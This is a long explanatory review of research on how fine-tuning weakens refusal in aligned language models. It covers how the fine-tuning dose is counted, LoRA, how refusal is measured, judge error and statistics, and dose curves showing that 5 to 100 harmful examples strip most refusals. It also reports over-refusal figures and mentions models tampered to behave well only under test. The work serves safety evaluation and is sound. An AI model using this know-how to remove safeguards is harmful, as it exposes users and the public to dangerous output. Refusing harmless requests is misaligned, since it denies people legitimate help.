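# How much fine-tuning it takes to erode refusal in aligned language models

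## Refusal, fine-tuning and how a dose is counted

A large language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then use alignment training to teach the pretrained model to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an aligned model as one that keeps its general ability to follow instructions and refuses harmful queries.

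Many organisations then train the aligned model a little further on their own examples, so that it better handles their documents, tone or kind of problem. This is called fine-tuning, and the aligned model before fine-tuning is the starting model. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal. How much it takes became a pressing question when Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that ten harmful examples can be enough. They also described a case in which a company with no bad intentions fine-tunes an aligned model as a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original alignment, and does not notice that the chatbot will now produce harmful content unrelated to school.

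Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful queries paired with refusals, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The model learns cues from those queries, including some unrelated to harm, so it also refuses harmless requests that contain them. This over-refusal may affect someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program.

Refusal covers more than dangerous knowledge. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from OpenAI, to read out *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by Dr. Seuss. The starting model declined on copyright grounds and offered a summary. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model answered the same request by reciting the book from its opening lines. The starting model therefore already had most of what it needed to recite the book, and fine-tuning changed whether it would do so.

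Researchers measure refusal by giving a model hundreds of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines. The harmfulness rate is the share of its answers that a judge, meaning a rule or another model that labels answers, marks as harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%. As Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a model can respond safely to a harmful question without refusing it, for instance by explaining the risks and pointing to useful resources.

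### What fine-tuning optimises

Each training example for a chat model has three parts: a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), a user's message, and the response that the model should learn to give. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that those responses become more probable. For a training set of $m$ examples, the objective that Qi and colleagues give is

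$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the starting model and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The letters $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, the user's message and the response in example $i$. The loss, $-\log p$, is large when the model gives the desired response a low probability and falls to zero as that probability approaches one. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. Guo and colleagues write the same objective as an average instead of a sum, which leaves the best weights unchanged.

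The sum includes only the training examples, so no term rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests outside the training set. Refusal survives only if the change in the weights happens not to disturb it. The same formula trains a model to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them, depending on whether the answers $a_i$ refuse or comply.

Training lowers the loss through small updates called gradient steps. In each step, the software computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each trainable weight would reduce it, and shifts all of those weights at once. The learning rate sets how far they move; Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a multiplier on each adjustment. The step should make the model slightly more likely to produce the responses in that batch. It may also slightly change other behaviours that depend on the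 same weights, including refusal.

### Counting the dose

The dose is the amount of fine-tuning that a model receives, counted in examples, epochs and gradient steps. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. One formula ties the counts together:

gradient steps = epochs × examples / batch size

In one run, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's open-weight chat model, on 10 harmful examples for 5 epochs at a batch size of 10. Each batch held the entire training set, so the run took 5 steps, one per epoch. They also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. That run used about 50,000 examples for one epoch at a batch size of 128, which comes to about 390 steps.

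The table lists these two runs alongside others that Qi and colleagues did on the same starting model. Dolly is another collection of ordinary instructions, written by employees of the software company Databricks.

| Training set | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, smallest set | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful, largest set | 100 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Dolly | 14,624 | 1 | 128 | about 115 |
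| Alpaca | about 50,000 | 1 | 128 | about 400 |
| Alpaca, smaller batches | about 50,000 | 1 | 16 | about 3,100 |

The number of examples doesn't fully measure the dose of fine-tuning, because both Alpaca runs used identical data but one updated the weights eight times as often as the other. The number of steps comes closer but is still incomplete, because steps differ in size. The learning rate was 0.00005 in the harmful runs and 0.00002 in the Alpaca run at batch size 128. Comparing two results therefore requires the learning rate as well as the dose.

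More recent work uses doses between these extremes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* focuses on runs with 100 harmless examples. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 2,000 grade-school maths problems for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0002. One epoch of 2,000 examples takes 125 steps at a batch size of 16 and 500 steps at a batch size of 4.

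### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) to save money and memory. Fully fine-tuning GPT-3 for several tasks would have meant storing and running a separate set of 175 billion weights for each task.

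Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Such a matrix, $W$, turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. LoRA adds a correction:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to $k$ numbers. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the original model (*BaLoRA*, 2026). After training, the software can add $BA$ into $W$, so the fine-tuned model takes no more compute to run than the original.

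Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × 4,096 numbers in $A$ and 4,096 × 8 in $B$, a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. Doubling the rank doubles the count. A team using LoRA must also choose which matrices to correct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, tried ranks 16 and 64, and at each rank they corrected only two kinds of matrix in one setup and all the linear layers in another.

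Training so few numbers doesn't guarantee that a method leaves refusal mostly intact. The correction applies to every input that passes through the matrix, including harmful requests, and a few well-placed changes may be enough to switch a refusal off. Only experiments that run both methods on the same data can settle the question.

### Harmful, harmless and mixed data

Harmful data consist of harmful requests and answers that comply with them. Harmless data are ordinary examples, such as maths problems, summaries or customer questions. Mixed data contain both. A company can end up with mixed data by accident if a few of the old support transcripts it trains on broke the model developer's policy.

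Whether a training example counts as harmful data depends on the answer as much as the request. A harmful request followed by a refusal does not count. Alignment training uses such examples, and a team can add them to its own training set as protection.

"Harmless" therefore needs a closer definition than it usually gets. Guo and colleagues require that the data contain neither harmful content nor demonstrations of refusal. The original Alpaca set of 52,000 examples does not obviously meet the second condition. Qi and colleagues searched it for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples before training, and they removed 387 from Dolly in the same way. Two papers that both report training on Alpaca may therefore have used different data. A team that fine-tunes on the unfiltered version may be giving its model some practice in refusing, and should expect somewhat different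 results from a team that filtered.

### Who fine-tunes, and what they must decide

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen can fine-tune it with their own choice of data, method, learning rate and number of steps, and the developer has no technical means of checking the result. Customers of a fine-tuning service instead upload a dataset, and the provider trains the model on its own machines and lets them use it without giving them the weights.

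Customers of a fine-tuning service control less of the dose. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs. Google also sells fine-tuning of its closed Gemini models, as described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. The limits Google Cloud listed at the end of 2025 allowed a customer to submit up to 10 million text examples and choose among four adapter sizes.

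OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Much of the early evidence on closed models comes from this service, so it describes a method that will soon be unavailable.

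Other companies sell fine-tuning of open-weight models, so customers don't need their own hardware. The Decoder reported on one such service, Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines. Tinker uses LoRA so that several training runs can share the same machines, and it became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company has since released its own open-weight model, Inkling, which it describes as a good base for customisation but not the strongest model available, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Google also tunes open models for customers, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Google Cloud recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data, though full fine-tuning can potentially give higher quality (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

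Whoever runs the job has a series of decisions to make, and a careless one early on can spoil the rest. Vishnubhotla and colleagues give a telling case. Two much-cited methods for preserving refusal, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, came with experiments that differed in the layers trained, the rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. Nobody can tell from the published figures which method works better. A sensible order for a team is this:

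1. How to measure refusal. The team picks its test requests and its judge before training and runs them on the starting model, since a harmfulness rate of 10% means one thing if the starting model scored 0% and another if it scored 9%. Harmless test requests belong in the set too, to catch over-refusal.
2. Which data to train on, and whether any harmful examples have slipped in.
3. Which method and settings to use: full fine-tuning or LoRA, the rank, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing them by performance on the task that the fine-tuning is for, because a safety result at settings that nobody would deploy has little practical meaning.
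4. Which starting model to use. Many teams settle this first, out of habit or because of a contract, but they can compare candidates fairly only with the same test, data and settings for each.
5. Which protection to add if refusal still falls too far, such as refusal examples in the training set or a training method that limits how far the weights can move.

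## How to measure refusal before and after fine-tuning

Refusal has to be measured before fine-tuning as well as after, because aligned models differ widely in how much they refuse. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested two chat models on the same 240 harmful requests before training them further. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the requests and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 5.8%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) excluded another version of Mistral-7B from its experiments because that model had little refusal to lose, refusing only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

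### Keeping the comparison fair

The test should compare two models that differ only in their weights. Both should get the same prompts, system prompt and sampling settings, which control how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The most important setting is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word (greedy decoding), and higher values add more randomness. *RAS* (2026) describes a simple version of the test that uses greedy decoding, limits each answer to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and uses the same judge and instruction for every version of the model.

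Some models open with a warning and then comply, so a short cap on response length can cut off the answer before the harmful part.

The tests should use the system prompt that the deployed model will have. A team that changes both the system prompt and the weights needs to test the starting model under both the old and the new prompt to tell which change moved the score. Test prompts must also stay out of the training data, especially when the team adds refusal examples as protection. Lee and colleagues took their training examples and test prompts from different sources for this reason.

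Each model then gets five scores:

| Score | Prompts | What the judge decides | Bad sign after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests, asked directly | Does the answer decline? | It falls |
| Harmfulness rate | The same requests | Does the answer give harmful help? | It rises |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Does the answer decline? | It rises |
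| Jailbreak resistance | Harmful requests inside published jailbreak prompts | Does the answer give harmful help? | More harmful answers than before |
| Coherence | All of the above | Is the answer readable and on topic? | It falls |

The comparison should exclude jailbreak prompts that already work on the starting model, because their success on the fine-tuned model isn't evidence that fine-tuning eroded refusal. When Lee and colleagues tested a repaired model against jailbreak templates, they counted only the cases in which the original model refused the templated request. Both models should also get the same number of attempts per request, because more attempts give a faulty judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, 100 attempts at one request will produce at least one false alarm about 63% of the time.

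### Why one score misleads

A judge for harmful content is not enough to measure refusal, because an answer it rates safe may not be a refusal. Lee and colleagues compared two labels for each of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. One came from a text rule that looked for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" in the first 400 characters. The other came from Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The labels disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. In 8,917 of those cases, the rule found no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. In the other 736, the rule found a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the answer unsafe.

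An error of about 10% can distort the comparison because it doesn't affect both models equally. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful examples, with and without a protection that held some of the layers fixed. Safe answers that weren't refusals made up 7% of the total without the protection and 30% with it. A typical one restated the request and then remarked that it was illegal. Counting every safe answer as a refusal would have credited the protection with refusals the models never gave, while searching only for refusal phrases would have missed that the answers had become less harmful. A team therefore needs to measure both refusals and safe answers.

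Over-refusal has to be measured separately, with harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. One of Lee and colleagues' attempts to restore a damaged Qwen model brought its refusal rate on harmful requests back to 98%, against 99% for the original. But the restored model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original refused none. Models can also over-refuse before fine-tuning. The Llama model that gave so few harmful answers in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard, a collection of difficult borderline cases. It refused only 4.8% of those in XSTest, an easier set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

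The rates also don't measure how bad a harmful answer is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) took answers to hate-speech requests that a judge had labelled as compliant and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API, a moderation tool from Google. Asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model produced a complaint about the economy that scored 0.04 out of 1, while a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of abuse that scored 0.90. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service. It gave fewer harmful answers than before, but a few of them were threats or sexual insults of a kind that the researchers had not seen from the starting model.

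### Choosing and checking the judge

A text rule takes little compute and gives the same label every time, but it depends on wording. Even the shape of an apostrophe can matter, so in some tests Lee and colleagues converted curly apostrophes to straight ones before matching. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7 million answers, rejects text rules because they handle partial help and polite half-refusals badly. It uses two large models from different developers as judges, so that one model family's blind spots don't determine the result.

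A model used as a judge follows its instructions, so they have to specify how to label borderline answers. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its judge to count an answer as compliance if it opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful content. The paper's over-refusal test counts answering a harmless prompt as correct and refusing it as a mistake.

A judge that is suitably cautious on harmful prompts can be too lenient on harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used a judge that labelled 118 of 120 hand-checked answers correctly. It counted an answer as compliant even if the model refused first and then offered generic suggestions. On harmful requests this is cautious, because it overstates the danger. On harmless requests it makes the model look more helpful than it is, because a refusal followed by vague advice doesn't answer the user's question. The study therefore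 measured over-refusal with a second judge that defined compliance more strictly, and its labels came closest to those of human readers.

When judges grade answers on a scale, evaluators must also choose the cut-off for harm. *DataShield* (2026), a study of risky fine-tuning data, has GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 and counts 4 and 5 as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also used a five-point scale, with human readers, but counted level 3, partial help with heavy caveats, as harmful. Fine-tuned models may well give many level 3 answers, so changing the cut-off between two tests can create a false decline in refusal or hide a real one.

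*A Coin Flip for Safety* is also the strongest warning against trusting a judge unchecked. It compares four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, on answers from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack, and finds that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The human readers saw only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the clear refusals that any judge gets right, so the result doesn't mean that judges mislabel half of all ordinary answers. But a judge's "harmful" label can still be wrong often enough to change a conclusion, and the error rate varies with the model being judged. Fine-tuning changes a model's style of answering, so accuracy figures from the judge's developer may not apply to the fine-tuned model.

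The remedy is to read some answers by hand, from both models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the flagged share by the judge's precision, the fraction of flagged answers that really are harmful. Because its readers saw only flagged answers, that correction leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed. A team that also reads some unflagged answers can allow for both errors:

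$$\text{harmfulness} = f \times \text{precision} + (1 - f) \times \text{miss rate}$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that the judge flags, and the miss rate is the fraction of unflagged answers that turn out to be harmful. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 200 answers, or 15%. The team reads all 30 and finds 18 harmful, a precision of 0.6. It then reads 50 of the unflagged answers and finds one harmful, a miss rate of 0.02. The corrected rate is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 10.7%. The miss rate is only a rough estimate because it rests on a single harmful answer.

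### When the answers stop making sense

Fine-tuning on a narrow answer format can make refusal tests unreliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks, two of which had very short answers, one letter for a multiple-choice science question and true or false for a reading question. Some of the models then answered everything that way, including the harmful test requests. One fine-tuned Llama model replied "FALSE" when asked to help destroy the evidence of a killing, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. Llama Guard also labelled many one-letter answers from a Qwen model unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

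Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard fails here because such exchanges look nothing like its training data. They compared many saved versions of one Qwen model and found that the harmfulness rate rose as the answers became less coherent. A team that measured only the harmfulness rate would conclude that training on science quizzes had made the model dangerous, when it had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

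They recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

The sum runs over the $T$ tokens of the answer, and $p$ is the probability that the measuring model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. A perplexity of 50 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is one in fifty. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model. Lee and colleagues used the model from before fine-tuning, and counted a refusal as coherent only if its perplexity was below 50.

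Text with low perplexity can still be incoherent, however. When a model gets stuck repeating one phrase, its output is very easy to predict and so has low perplexity. Lee and colleagues therefore added a check for repetition, which caught 1,273 of the 28,417 refusals that had been classified as coherent. Most of the repetitive refusals came from a single control experiment.

Open questions may be the wrong test for a model meant to answer only with a letter, such as A or B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the task, for instance as multiple-choice questions, so that the test resembles the model's real use. This is sensible for a model that users can reach only through a fixed form, but a model that users can also chat with needs both tests.

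### How much the benchmark matters

A benchmark here is a published list of test requests, often with its own judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues pooled 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. SORRY-Bench supplied 440, spread evenly over 44 kinds of risk, BeaverTails-Eval supplied 700, and XSTest supplied 200. The other 500, which they call BeaverTails-Intent, were prompts that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 78.

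They then scored the same fine-tuned models on each list. After training on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harmfulness rate than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on BeaverTails-Intent. The model and the judge were the same in both tests, so the choice of questions determined whether maths training appeared to make the model safer or more dangerous.

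Changing the judge can have a similar effect. For models trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the harmfulness rate from Llama Guard with the compliance rate from SORRY-Bench's own judge. The compliance rate was generally higher. In Llama-3.2-1B, their smallest model, harmfulness sometimes fell between the first epoch and the fifth while compliance rose.

An average refusal rate also doesn't cover harms missing from the test list. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started with 320 requests from HarmBench, another common benchmark, and removed those about copyright, leaving 240. That is reasonable for a study of dangerous help, but their test could not have detected the change that Qi and colleagues saw when their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo began to recite Dr. Seuss. A team should use at least two lists, report each separately, and add requests from its own field. A bank, for example,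 should test its assistant with questions about fraud that no general benchmark covers in much depth.

### How much results vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues tested how much results vary when the whole experiment is repeated with the same prompts, judge and settings. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 harmless examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved every model after each of five epochs and tested it on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench.

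Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. On 440 requests, that is a difference of about 40 answers between two models trained with the same data and settings. A team that tried a new protection in only one of these runs might mistake this difference for the protection's effect, and conclude that it helped or did harm depending on which run used it.

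Randomness in generating the answers adds to this. Fraser and colleagues gave the same model the 440 requests five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the score changed each time, generally by more for fine-tuned models than for starting models. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one run and wrote racist abuse in another.

The Llama models also had a higher average harmfulness score at temperature 0.7 than at zero, although the ranges for the five seeds overlapped. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. Published benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, so results reported on the same benchmark may come from different tests. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users will be able to choose, and repeating both the training and the test. Five training runs may be too expensive for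 a large model, but two or three are far more informative than one. Greedy decoding gives the cleanest comparison of the weights, but repeated runs at the deployed temperature are needed to show what users will get.

A provider's policies can complicate tests of a closed model. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' work on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that their account had been generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of SORRY-Bench's questions on political persuasion. They dropped those 10 questions and used the other 430. OpenAI's training log also showed a policy check on each new model before its release to the customer, so the scores reflect the provider's safeguards as well as the fine-tuning. Researchers testing a closed model should ask the provider before sending hundreds of harmful requests, and if they have to drop a question, they should drop it for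 both the original and the fine-tuned model.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives no harmful answers to 50 harmful requests. If its true harmfulness rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{50}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be nearly 6%, or about one in 17. When there are no harmful answers, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. With 100 prompts the limit is about 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers.

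Detecting a change takes more. Let $p_1$ be the starting model's rate, $p_2$ the fine-tuned model's rate and $\bar{p}$ their average. With separate prompts for each model, the usual formula for the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 435 prompts per model. With 50 per model, the test would detect that rise only about one time in six.

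Large changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 50% takes only about 15 prompts per model. Lee and colleagues could use 50 or 100 prompts because their harmful fine-tuning typically cut refusal from above 90% to almost nothing. A team that fine-tunes on its own harmless data is looking for smaller shifts, which a test of that size will usually miss.

These formulas assume that each prompt is an independent draw. SORRY-Bench has ten requests for each kind of risk, and fine-tuning that weakens refusal on one of them will probably weaken it on the other nine. The benchmark's 440 prompts therefore provide somewhat less information than 440 unrelated ones would.

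### What pairing the prompts changes

Both models answer the same prompts, so the team can compare them prompt by prompt. Some requests draw a harmful answer from almost any model and others from almost none. Comparing two totals leaves that variation in, while comparing each prompt with itself removes it. Here is an invented result for 200 prompts:

| | Fine-tuned: harmful | Fine-tuned: not harmful | Total |
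|---|---|---|---|
| Starting: harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Starting: not harmful | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. A standard test that treats the two columns of answers as unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.06, which many people would call inconclusive. McNemar's test instead uses only the 14 prompts whose label changed, of which 12 raised the rate and 2 lowered it. If fine-tuning had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The estimated rise is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 8.6.

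Pairing also lowers the number of prompts needed, by an amount that depends on how many labels change. Write $\psi$ for the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction and $\delta$ for the difference between the two rates. Then

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.842\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For the same rise from 5% to 10%, if every change is from safe to harmful, $\psi$ is 0.05 and 155 prompts are enough. If 7% of prompts become harmful and 2% become safe, $\psi$ is 0.09 and the test needs 281. If the two models' answers are no more alike than chance, the test again needs about 435. A team doesn't know $\psi$ in advance, so 435 is a sensible target, and pairing then adds power without requiring more prompts.

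Pairing can't account for random variation between training runs. The calculation above applies to one fine-tuned model, and Fraser and colleagues' gap of 0.73 to 0.82 arose on identical prompts. More prompts would have measured each of those two models more precisely but would not have made them more alike. Measuring one model precisely may be enough if the team will deploy that exact model, but to claim that a dataset or method is safe, it has to train several models and report how much their results vary.

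A result with no significant difference isn't a pass either, since a small test often misses real differences. It is better to decide before training how large a rise would be unacceptable, and pass the model only if the top of the estimated range falls below that limit. A team that set its limit at 5 points would fail the model in the example.

### What a pass leaves open

Fraser and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only in English, and both groups say that results may differ in other languages. A model that refuses in English may comply in Portuguese, so a team with Portuguese users should translate the prompts and check that its judge works on Portuguese answers. Fraser and colleagues also list the system prompt among the settings they didn't vary, and a customer who can write a new one may get different behaviour from the same weights. Ordinary tests also can't rule out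 deliberate tampering, because someone may have altered the model to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

A passing result also stops being valid when anyone trains the model again. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in a row, in all six possible orders, and measured harmfulness after each task. The harmfulness rate after training on science questions was 10.4% when they came first and averaged 47.7% when they came last. Testing the science data only on a fresh model would have badly underestimated its effect on a model already trained on the other two tasks. The full test therefore has to follow every round of training, and it should compare the new model with both the original and the previous version. Otherwise several small declines, each within the limit, can add up to a large one.

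## How many harmful examples it takes

Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples has removed most refusals from nearly every aligned model researchers have tried this on, and for some models five examples were enough. The number depends on the model, the training settings and random variation between runs. The best-known figures date from 2023 and come from models that few teams would choose today, but later studies reused much of the experimental design.

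### The results from 2023

Qi and colleagues based their test on the prohibited uses in Meta's policy for Llama 2 and OpenAI's usage policy. They grouped these uses into 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and collected 30 harmful requests for each, 330 in total. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, using the policy, the request and a scoring guide. Their harmfulness rate counts only answers that scored 5, so partial help doesn't raise it.

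For training they drew sets of 10, 50 and 100 examples from a public Anthropic collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. They checked by hand that every example was harmful and that none appeared in the test. Each run lasted five epochs, and the starting and fine-tuned models answered at temperature zero under the same system prompt. These are the harmfulness rates:

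| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The starting Llama model gave a fully harmful answer to one of the 330 requests. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, it did so for 165. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to teach these models to refuse.

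For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results with 10 and 50 examples differ by six answers out of 330, which is about one standard error. Ten examples already produced nearly the largest effect this test could measure, so the model's refusals began to erode with fewer than ten, a range the experiment did not cover. The effect on the Llama model depended more on the number of examples, rising clearly between 10 and 50 but no further at 100.

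Other groups soon reported similar results, which Fraser and colleagues summarise in their review. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples removed the models' safeguards but preserved their other abilities. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Lermen and Rogers-Smith applied LoRA to Mistral's Mixtral model and to Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 100% to about 1%. The 70-billion-weight result mattered at the time because it showed that a much larger model could lose its refusals just as completely, and cheaply.

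### Dose curves on newer models

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on small numbers of harmful examples. They fine-tuned six open-weight models on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, three times at each size. The repeated runs used different examples, initial LoRA values, batch orders and test requests. The examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of requests with answers labelled for harm, and the test requests came from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. Training used LoRA at rank 16 for three epochs with a batch size of 4, so 5 examples took at most 6 gradient steps and 100 examples took 75.

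All six starting models refused at least 91% of the harmful requests. Lee and colleagues counted refusal as removed if the fine-tuned model refused no more than 20% of them. The table shows how many of the three runs at each dose met that threshold.

| Starting model | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
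| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Five examples removed refusal in 7 of 18 runs, and ten did so in 11 of 18. All 54 runs with 25 or more examples removed refusal. A model can appear as a zero in the table even if fine-tuning weakened its refusal, for example from 99% of requests to 40%.

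The entries near the boundary are also less certain than they look. Lee and colleagues tested each model in this sweep on only 40 requests, so the 20% cut-off is just eight answers. OLMo-2-13B kept its refusals at both 5 and 10 examples in a separate set of runs, although all three of its runs in the sweep failed at 10. Its threshold under these settings is probably close to 10 examples, and chance determines which side of it a run falls on.

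After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the six models refused between 0% and 6% of harmful requests, and Llama Guard rated 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe. Three of the models, tested after fine-tuning on 25 to 100 examples, also stopped refusing the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in XSTest. They had refused about 3.5% of these before fine-tuning, so a team that tracked only over-refusal would have seen a small improvement.

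Lee and colleagues also repeated the 100-example experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model from the 2023 study, again with full fine-tuning. Across three runs, Llama Guard rated between 63% and 97% of the answers unsafe. The 80.0% that Qi and colleagues measured falls inside that range, which supports the old result, but a single run could have landed anywhere in that 34-percentage-point range.

More evidence at ten examples comes from Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, who needed an unprotected baseline for a protective training method. They fine-tuned five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with plain LoRA on ten synthetic harmful examples, and tested each on three lists of harmful requests. The harmfulness rate ended between 67.5% and 79%. On AdvBench the five models were only five points apart:

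| Starting model | Harmfulness rate on AdvBench after 10 examples |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.5% |
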